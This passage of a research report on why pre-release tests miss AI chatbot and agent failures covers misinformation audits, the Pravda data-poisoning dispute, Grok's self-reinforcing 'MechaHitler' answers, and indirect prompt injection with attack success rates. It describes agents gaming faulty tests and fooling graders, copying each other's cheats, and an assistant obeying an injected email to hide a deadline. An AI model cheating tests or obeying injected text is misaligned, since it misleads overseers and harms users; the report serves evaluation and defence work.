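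The disappearance of refusals matters more for testing than the exact size of the increase. An evaluator who tested a chatbot without search in 2024 would have recorded many refusals on recent events and might have concluded that the chatbot handled them safely. That result no longer applied once the developer connected the chatbot to live search. A chatbot needs a new test when its developer adds search or changes its rules for refusing.

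More recent rates are scarce. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for eleven chatbots in January 2026. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May with eleven chatbots and ten new claims, but its public page, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026*, gives no overall rate and directs readers to a report they must request. A fall from 35% to about 28% is well within the month-to-month variation in 2025.

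### The NPR and NewsGuard test

The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard got a more favourable result when they tested six chatbots in mid-July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* covers 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the narrative was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, which debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

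NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately in the body and reached the right conclusion. It labelled answers that met only some of these criteria "muddled" and counted them as failures. Meta AI, for example, attributed a report on Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and mentioned in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

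In comparing chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures to challenge the story. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. The measure favors search engines, since one sound link among several false ones is enough to pass and the user still has to choose it. This makes the chatbots' lead more impressive. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing's result is based on fewer than 15 summaries, because it produced one for less than half of the thirty questions.

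Chatbots debunked false claims 65% of the time in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit and 75% of the time in NPR's July 2026 test, but the tests differed too much to show that chatbots improved. NPR left out the malicious prompts, which make up a third of a NewsGuard audit. A chatbot that debunked 75% of neutral and leading questions and 45% of malicious ones would score 75% on NPR's test and 65% on NewsGuard's. The 45% is made up, but prompt style did affect the results of NewsGuard's April 2026 audit of Mistral's Le Chat. The chatbot repeated false claims about Iran in half of all English answers and in 60% of those to leading prompts, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation*. NPR also tested only the six most used chatbots, while the 2025 audit included smaller ones such as Inflection's Pi. Some of NPR's narratives were seven months old by July, so fact-checkers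 had had time to answer them.

Google disputed the method. Its spokesperson told NPR that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and links, and that the queries were "rare" and unlike normal use. This may well be true, and it limits what the test can show. Because the researchers chose the questions, the test measures how often a system fails when someone asks about one of these narratives, not how often people ask. Google could estimate that from its logs, but the statement NPR published has no figure. Rarity is also a weaker defence for breaking news than for most subjects. Hardly anyone searches for a particular monastery until it burns, and then many people search for it within a few days, when there are the fewest reliable pages about the fire.

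### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers disagree about how much of this false content gets into answers because someone aimed it at AI systems. The argument centres on the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites a warning from the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network seemed intended to influence chatbots more than human readers. People call this tactic "LLM grooming", whether the text gets into models' training data or into the search results that chatbots read.

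In March 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false stories from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the stories a third of the time, often citing Pravda pages. The audit used 15 stories dating from April 2022 to February 2025, according to The Decoder.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review). On one day in April 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, repeating each from several accounts in Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The Pravda citations were almost all from Copilot, and they came in response to narrow prompts about details that appeared in Pravda stories and hardly anywhere else. The researchers argue that if grooming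 worked, Pravda pages should have turned up for all kinds of questions. They conclude that chatbots cite the network when they find nothing better.

They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safeguards, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. These faults could explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. Timing could too, because NewsGuard's findings had been public for over six weeks by the second test, long enough for companies to act on them. Only three of the Harvard study's 13 prompts concerned widely debunked claims, so its contrast between broad and narrow questions depends on those three.

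The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Sadeghi, on NewsGuard's side, also blames data voids. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre at Bucha, which reporters had covered thoroughly, every chatbot except DeepSeek gave a correct account. A void does not rule out intent, because a campaign that publishes on everything would be cited mainly where it has no competition, which is the pattern Alyukov and colleagues found. They reply that a network targeting voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda republishes whatever its sources produce. That is a fair point about Pravda's strategy, but it does not show that the strategy fails. Guerra and colleagues have since shown that someone who picks a void on purpose can fill it with one page.

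The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports about 40,000 English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", but its tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B are less decisive. That model was trained on text up to December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed. When given the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT, the model completed the text almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from another Russian campaign with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so the number of archived pages is evidently a poor guide to what a model memorises.

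### What each explanation implies for testing

If false claims come from the training data, a test before release can find them. The tester turns search off and asks about claims that were circulating before the training data ended, and the result stays valid until the weights change. But a claim invented after release cannot be in the weights of a model that is already in use, so it has to come from retrieval. Training on Pravda pages might make a model more likely to repeat such a claim as true, and a tester could check for that tendency.

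If data voids are the main cause, the choice of questions determines the result. A test of famous, thoroughly debunked stories will make almost any system look reliable. Testers would need questions in several languages on obscure and very recent subjects, chosen because reliable pages are scarce. Hindi should be one of the languages, since the chatbots in the Stanford test averaged 79% on Hindi news and about 90% in the other languages. Testers can also create a void by inventing a subject, as Guerra and colleagues did, to estimate how often a system fails when a false page has no competition. They cannot measure in advance how many voids news events will create after release, or how long each will last.

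People who deliberately plant false claims can move them to new domains. DFRLab notes that developers can block a known propaganda site during retrieval, without retraining the model. But when NewsGuard repeated its Pravda audit in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing the network and were repeating Russian claims from other sites. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a 24% failure rate for that month, counting refusals as failures. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders judged whether 2,183 search results from January 2024, in nine languages, supported pro-Kremlin narratives. About 18% did, and a blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of those because mainstream sites carried the same narratives. Some of the narratives are opinions that a reputable newspaper might argue, such as that sanctions mainly hurt Europe,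 so not every missed page should be counted as an outright falsehood. Even so, a tester who checks only whether a system avoids listed domains will overestimate how well it avoids the narratives those domains publish.

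## Systems that read the results of their own behaviour

In the cases so far, people outside the system wrote the false content. In a feedback loop, the system instead reads its own earlier answers or what people have written about them. An agent's saved memory can similarly carry text from one session to the next.

Days after Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got the chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions and posted them on Twitter. When he later asked what it thought of him, it searched the web, found the posts and called him a threat to its security and privacy. Microsoft could not have included those posts in a test before release, because von Hagen got the instructions from the released product.

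### Grok and its surname

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. When users tag Grok in a thread on X, it replies publicly. Over the first weekend of July 2025, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every user message. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that a new line instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted stereotypes about Jews and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. xAI removed the line that day, and Grok stopped posting text.

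xAI blamed other instructions. It traced the posts to an update made at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model" and said the update had been active for 16 hours, as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced a fuller statement on his blog (Willison, 2025). In it, xAI said that it had experimented with the instructions and found three lines responsible. One told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to follow earlier posts in the thread, hateful ones included. Grok's own replies were part of those threads, so one hateful reply could have encouraged the next.

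The posts drew news coverage and jokes that Grok thought it was Hitler. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. By 13 July, Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, was answering "Hitler" when users asked it to reply with only its surname. xAI explained two days later that the model had no surname, so it searched the internet and picked up the viral "MechaHitler" meme.

Some outside users reproduced the answer. TechIssuesToday (2025) embeds a screen recording by the user Riley Goodside in which Grok 4 Heavy answers "Hitler" in five out of five separate chats. Other users got "Smith", "4" or "none", and some got "Hitler" from the ordinary version of Grok 4. One screenshot shows the model's reasoning log citing recent X posts about Grok 4 Heavy giving its surname as "Hitler", so Grok was using posts that people shared because the answer was shocking as evidence for that answer.

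The screenshot is better evidence for the later part of the loop than for the beginning. Nobody outside xAI could rerun the question against the web as it stood before 8 July, so the claim that the meme produced the first such answer depends on the company's account. The claim is plausible because the posts appeared only a day before Grok 4's release, so the model is very unlikely to have learned about them in training.

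### Searches for Musk's opinions

Grok 4 also searched when users asked for its opinions. In *Grok* (2025), Willison reports asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. On his first attempt, the log showed that Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". When another user asked the same question, the log showed that Grok searched for its own past statements and consulted 40 web pages before answering "Palestine". AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* describes a similar search for Musk's posts in reply to a question about colonizing Mars.

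Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to consult Musk. He guessed that the model could identify xAI's owner and searched for the owner's views when someone asked for its own. When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. xAI's explanation matched his guess. It said the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said. Only the search for Grok's past statements is strictly a feedback loop, but the searches for Musk's posts still made the answer depend on what Musk had posted, which could change after testing.

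xAI changed the prompt in stages. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), a note on 13 July said that following the developers' public statements was not the desired policy and that a fix to the model itself was in progress. On 15 July, xAI added an instruction to answer from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". A separate change, which Willison (2025) quotes, told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching on those subjects. xAI later added "even when asked".

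Avoiding the search reduces exposure, and distrusting the results reduces the conditional failure rate. The instruction's drawback is that someone who asks Grok what it posted on 8 July wants information that is on the web but almost certainly not in the model's weights.

A tester could have found part of this problem before release by asking Grok 4 about itself and noticing that it searched for the answer. The tester could then have added invented pages about Grok to the search results to see whether its answers relied on them. But a snapshot of the search results from a week before release would have contained no "MechaHitler" posts, so a tester who used it unaltered might have seen a harmless answer.

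### Performative prediction

Researchers had a theory of such loops before chatbots searched the web. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, or size of the error, on a piece of data Z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

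PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Perdomo and colleagues also define a decoupled risk, in which one model shapes the data and another makes the predictions:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(Z; θ′)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A test before release measures roughly DPR(old model, new model), the new model's risk on content that earlier systems helped to shape. Users will experience DPR(new model, new model), its risk on content that the new model itself has helped to shape.

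A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it brings about:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of DPR(θ_PS, θ).

Retraining a stable model on its own data would therefore leave it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all, taking into account that each alternative would bring about different data:

θ_PO = argmin over θ of PR(θ).

The stable and optimal models can differ. The paper's example is a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. In a simplified form, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. A model trained before deployment would predict 70%, but deploying it raises the true probability to 74%. If the developer keeps retraining, the model settles at the stable prediction of 75%, which matches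 the true probability. The optimal model predicts 83% when the true probability is about 77%. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because its prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to guess. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can be far from optimal.

Repeated retraining is certain to reach a stable model if the data do not respond too strongly to changes in the model. The condition is

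ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The loss must curve upward everywhere by at least γ, which gives it a single minimum, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. When ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below one. When ε is at least γ/β, retraining can fail to settle, and in one of the paper's examples it alternates between two opposite models forever.

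The convergence result does not carry over to a language model with fixed weights. Nobody retrains such a model between one answer and the next, so there is no sequence of models to converge. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. Grok 4 faced a different web on 13 July than on 9 July, partly because of its own answers. With the earlier notation and a subscript for time, a closer description would be

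answer_t = f(w, q, c_t) and c_{t+1} = h(c_t, answer_t, other events),

where h is however the outside content changes. The weights w stay fixed while the content c builds up.

The theory also fits imperfectly because the web reacts to what a model writes, not to its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) comes closer by letting the data depend on the model's predictions. A new system prompt could then count as a change of model even if the weights stayed the same, which suits Grok's case better.

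### When repetition feeds on itself

Whether a false claim spreads through such a loop depends on how many further repetitions each repetition causes. Call the average number R. In a simple case,

R = share of answers that someone publishes × later answers exposed by each published page × conditional failure rate.

In a hypothetical example, two chatbots each repeat a false claim ten times. They are equally likely to repeat the claim after reading it, but chatbot A's users publish its answers twice as often as chatbot B's users do.

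| Invented numbers | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that someone publishes | 2% | 1% |
| Later answers exposed by each page | 200 | 200 |
| Conditional failure rate | 30% | 30% |
| R | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Average repetitions at the start | 10 | 10 |
| After 5 rounds | 25 | 0.8 |
| After 10 rounds | 62 | 0.06 |
| After 20 rounds | 383 | under 0.001 |

After n rounds, the average number of repetitions is 10 × Rⁿ, which grows if R is above one and shrinks toward zero if R is below one. Chatbot B repeats the claim about 25 times in total before the claim disappears.

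A single-pass test runs each question once against fixed content and discards the answers. It would give both chatbots the same 30% conditional failure rate. The other two factors depend on users and search engines, so the test does not measure them. To find the difference, a tester would have to add the answers to the content and ask the questions again.

Even that might reveal nothing in a small trial. Only one in fifty of chatbot A's answers leads to a published page, so there is an 82% chance that none of the first ten does and the claim doesn't spread. The average of 1.2 repetitions per answer comes from rare pages that each cause about sixty.

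R would not stay constant in practice either. Copies of a claim compete for a few places in the search results, so the hundredth page adds less exposure than the first. Corrections also appear, and most of the errors Full Fact recorded came before it published its fact checks. On the other hand, people will share a chatbot's statement that its surname is "Hitler" far more eagerly than its mistake about a shop's opening hours.

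### Generated text in search indexes

Several studies have simulated this kind of loop. In an early one, *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), five language models answered questions using a collection of human-written documents. The researchers added the answers to the collection, ran the searches again and repeated the process for ten rounds. By the end, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 search results.

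That figure partly reflects the study's design. Five models each adding a text per round would produce about fifty texts per question by the tenth round, enough to fill the top 50, and no new human writing was added. The first round is better evidence that search methods favour generated text. There were only five generated texts per question at that point, yet most of the methods gave them the majority of the top five places. Some of those rankings may have been justified, though, because the texts were written for the exact question.

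Overall answer accuracy stayed about level over the ten rounds, so a tester who tracked only that would not have seen the search results become polarised. By the end, the top results almost always contained the right answer to questions the models answered correctly, but the right answer had almost disappeared from the top results for questions they got wrong, leaving little chance of correction.

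Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, found that accuracy was similarly steady with newer models. They started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and added one AI-written article per question in each of twenty rounds. When these articles made up 67% of the pool, they filled about 80% of the top ten results, while answer accuracy stayed between 68% and 71%. The articles would have filled 67% of the results under a neutral ranking, so the search methods' preference for them accounts for only about 13 points. The articles combined material from the original pages, and a grading model judged 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the original pages, which helps explain why accuracy held up.

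Yu and colleagues did not feed the system's answers back into the pool, so their experiment measures only the effect of more AI text. Druck and Smith (2026), who both work for the search-marketing company Graphite, did feed answers back in *RAG Collapse*. They gave a model web pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited for a question, and had it answer ten times. The model then expanded an answer into an article, which joined or replaced the original pages for the next round. They counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same products, people or places. For more general questions, they counted it as collapsed when every pair of answers they checked had essentially the same meaning.

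Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. In the most realistic version, the model's new articles had to compete with the original pages in a search. Of the answers to 742 questions comparing things such as products or restaurants, 7% had collapsed at the start and 74% by the end. Answers did not collapse in a control run without the model's own articles.

Collapse can make a chance result look like agreement, though it does not necessarily make an answer false. When asked about the best Twitch streamers, GPT-5.2 initially named xQc in half of its answers. After five rounds it named him every time and had dropped Ninja, whom it had often mentioned before. Nine runs of the same question ended with different sets of names. A tester who ran the loop once could learn that the answers tend to converge, but not which names they will converge on after release.

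After the first replacement, the models cited 39% of their own articles, compared with 9% of the AI-written pages already on the web and 7% of the human-written pages. Part of this gap probably arose because the models' articles answered the question so directly. Among sources that a grading model gave top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the gap narrowed only to 38% versus 13%. Druck and Smith suspect a bias towards a model's own work, but they can't tell whether it comes from the content or the style.

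Collapse probably happens faster in the simulations than it would on the real web, because nobody outside the loop publishes anything new and every generated article answers exactly the question that the model will face again. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they have not shown collapse happening on the real web. They do find that ChatGPT cites many pages that could contribute to it. The detector GPTZero classified 39% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in January 2026 as AI-written, and 43% in June. Allaham and Diakopoulos's lower figure of about 16% came from another detector and from questions on other subjects.

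### Agents that copy one another

A loop can run much faster when agents share their work directly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

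When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's previous submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Those two groups formed as the teams worked, so they may have differed in other ways, such as how easy their problems were to cheat on. Vaid therefore also planted cheats and compared agents on the same problems.

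| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone. A separate experiment suggests that the difference is largely due to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated even with nothing in the record.

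Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. The conditional failure rate in this setting ranges from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model.

Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one cheat out of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it. When an honest teammate warned agents about the cheat, 20% still cheated if the record had no label on it, and 82% did if it was labelled accepted. An operator who leaves rejected work where other agents can read it may still be spreading the method.

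Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The planted agent can't account for all of this, because it had only six neighbours, and 11% of the 191 agents that were free to choose is about 21. A follow-up experiment partly explains the rest. In it, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none of those with an empty record did. On a second problem, no agent in the networks cheated.

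All of these tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. In a case from Google DeepMind, agents began cheating without a planted example. Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 472* that 100 agents began work on 71 shared problems at 11:18. By 12:15 they had correctly solved 37, and then one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes they had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. A test that ended after 55 minutes would have missed the cheating.

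## Tool outputs that carry instructions or false information

If an agent can send email, change files or spend money, text that it reads through a tool can trigger a bad action as well as a bad answer. Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them.

People already knew that users could talk a chatbot out of its rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea that a stranger could also manipulate a chatbot, by leaving a prompt on a page that it would later read for somebody else. They tried this on Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, and found that instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when the user could not see them. The paper includes demonstrations and a catalogue of possible harms but no success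 rates.

### From an incoming email to an unwanted action

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant's email tool returns the messages in the inbox. One is about an important deadline. Another looks like marketing but contains text telling the assistant to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant does both, and the user misses the deadline with no reason to suspect the marketing email.

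| Part of the model's input | Who wrote it | What the model should do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The developer | Follow them |
| The request to check for urgent emails | The user | Follow it |
| The message about the deadline | A business contact | Report it |
| The marketing message with the instruction | A stranger | Report or ignore it, but not obey it |

All four parts reach the model in one sequence of text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats this as a new version of an old security problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from outside data. Ordinary software can enforce that separation. A well-written database program stores whatever a customer types in the name field as a name, even if it looks like a command. Developers of language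 models mark which text comes from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to give tool results less authority. But this training only makes a model tend to follow the marks, and unusual text can defeat that tendency.

A model can't ignore every instruction in a tool result. A user who asks it to work through a to-do list in a file wants it to follow the instructions there. The model has to judge which instructions its user would endorse, and it can get this wrong.

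An attacker can get text in front of an AI system much more easily by email than through a search engine. Greshake and colleagues distinguish passive delivery, where an attacker publishes a page and waits for a system to retrieve it, from active delivery, such as sending a message. The Cornell team had to find forum threads that research agents retrieved repeatedly. To reach an email assistant, an attacker needs only the address and a message that gets past the spam filter.

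EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's email and documents to answer employees' questions. Aim Security disclosed the flaw in June 2025. A stranger could email an employee instructions that, if Copilot retrieved them while answering a later question, could make it send internal data to the stranger. The employee didn't have to open the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers, so EchoLeak is a confirmed weakness in a released product but not a known attack.

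### False data and tools that change

A tool result can do harm without containing any instruction. Suppose an agent has to book the cheaper of two hotels, and one hotel's booking system returns a price that leaves out a large fee. The agent books the more expensive hotel, even though it followed only its user's instructions. Training a model to ignore commands in tool results doesn't help here, because the agent has to rely on tool results to do its job. It would need to check the price elsewhere, but the shopping agents that Bi and colleagues tested seldom did so, even when told to be cautious.

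Tools can also change after a company approves them. An agent usually learns what a tool does from a short description that the tool's owner writes and the system adds to the model's input. In a hypothetical case, a company tests a weather tool in March, sees that it returns forecasts and approves it. In June the owner adds a sentence to the description telling the model to include the user's home address in every request. The company's agent now reads this instruction at the start of each task, which could affect its behavior even if it never calls the tool. The model, the company's own code and the list of approved tools have not changed since March.

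The company could store the approved description and block the tool whenever the text changes. That would catch the added sentence, but not a program that starts returning false forecasts or keeping copies of what it receives while its description stays the same. If the program runs on the tool owner's computers, the company can only keep checking what the tool returns.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

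Before release, testers can place an injected instruction in a tool result and measure how often the AI fails, but the rate they find depends heavily on how they word the instruction.

CAISI showed in January 2025 that attacks written for a specific model can succeed far more often than existing ones. It tested the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the previous October, on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts built by researchers at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, the agent has an ordinary task to complete and encounters an injected one along the way. The upgraded model resisted the existing attacks much better than its predecessor had, and the best of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks to write them and others to test them. The best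 new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack environments, although the testers had not adapted them.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences in a similar way. Some of the defences protect against injected instructions and others against users who try to get harmful answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero, after testing against a fixed list of known attacks or an automated search that didn't take the defence into account. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive search, in which programs propose attacks, score the results and revise the better ones, and held a competition with more than 500 people. Attacks on most of the defences succeeded over 90% of the time. Two of the defences are meant to keep the model focused on the user's task, one by marking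 the text it should trust and the other by repeating the request after the outside content. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power and, in some tests, access to the model's internals. They wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how many resources an attacker would need to break them. An attacker with few resources might do much worse.

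The reason a fixed set gives so little assurance fits in one line. Let p(a) be how often an attack a succeeds against a particular system, S the fixed set of attacks in the test, and A everything an attacker could write. Then

average of p(a) over S ≤ highest p(a) in S ≤ highest p(a) in A.

The test score is the quantity on the left, and an attacker who can try attacks and revise them moves toward the quantity on the right. The score is therefore a lower bound on how often a determined attacker can succeed. CAISI's new attacks raised that bound from 11% to 81% without any change to the model. Testing against adaptive attackers gives a better lower bound but no upper bound, because A includes practically any text and nobody can try all of it.

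If hardly anyone attacks a product, it can fail far less often in use than it did even on the fixed set, but its failure rate can rise within days of someone publishing an attack that works.

### Where the attacks in a test come from

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a graphical interface, and in some scenarios another model simulated the tool results. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer also met conditions such as giving the user no sign of it. Seven scenarios required only the action, and two required only that the answer meet the conditions. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants succeeded at least once against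 every model. These rates are conditional on exposure to an attack, because every conversation contained the attacker's text.

The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. But the 44 attacks collected from Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. A tester who had collected attacks only from Qwen3 VL would have found none that worked on Opus 4.5, even though such attacks existed.

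Of the collected attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had developed some of those attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none against Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers added after the competition. The newer model may well be more robust, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an account of the same data, recommends competitions because participants keep looking for new attacks as defences improve. But the effort is uneven, because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across models and scenarios with only small changes in wording, and four of those families each came from a single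 person. Several models might have looked safer if those four people had not taken part.

### What the published rates count

The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is the share of about 12,000 attempts that succeeded, and many of those attempts came from people still working out what to try. Participants still succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. An attacker can reuse a text that works, so the 35% is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve. For every model, the success rate per attempt stayed roughly constant, so a longer competition would probably have produced more successful attacks.

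Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn, since participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But counting every failed draft and requiring the attack to be hidden both lower the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the conditions for the final answer. The published rates could therefore understate how often a skilled attacker would succeed if they didn't care whether the user noticed afterwards.

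Trying again can work even with the same text, because a model's responses vary from run to run. CAISI chose five injected tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. A single try succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI made 25 tries at each attack, the average rose to 80%. If p is the success rate of one try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

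1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt had a 57% chance of success on every task, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The average after 25 attempts reached only 80% because success rates differed between tasks. For example, four tasks at 71% and one at 0% would produce both of CAISI's averages. The actual rates were not split so neatly, but repetition evidently helped much less with some tasks than with others.

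Developers report such figures in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. VentureBeat gives results from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of a later card, covers Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which came out that June.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
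| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

The same model had no failures when writing code but a 79% failure rate when operating a graphical interface. A company that read only the coding result would have a poor idea of how the model might behave in a browser. The safeguards prevented about a quarter of the successful attacks at 200 attempts, so attackers who can keep trying still have a high success rate.

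Opus 4.8 has a worse coding result than the older Opus 4.6, but the percentages alone aren't enough to tell whether the model was less robust, the attacker was stronger or the scenarios were harder. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is more reliable because both figures come from the same card. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the public competition.

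### Memory as a delay between exposure and harm

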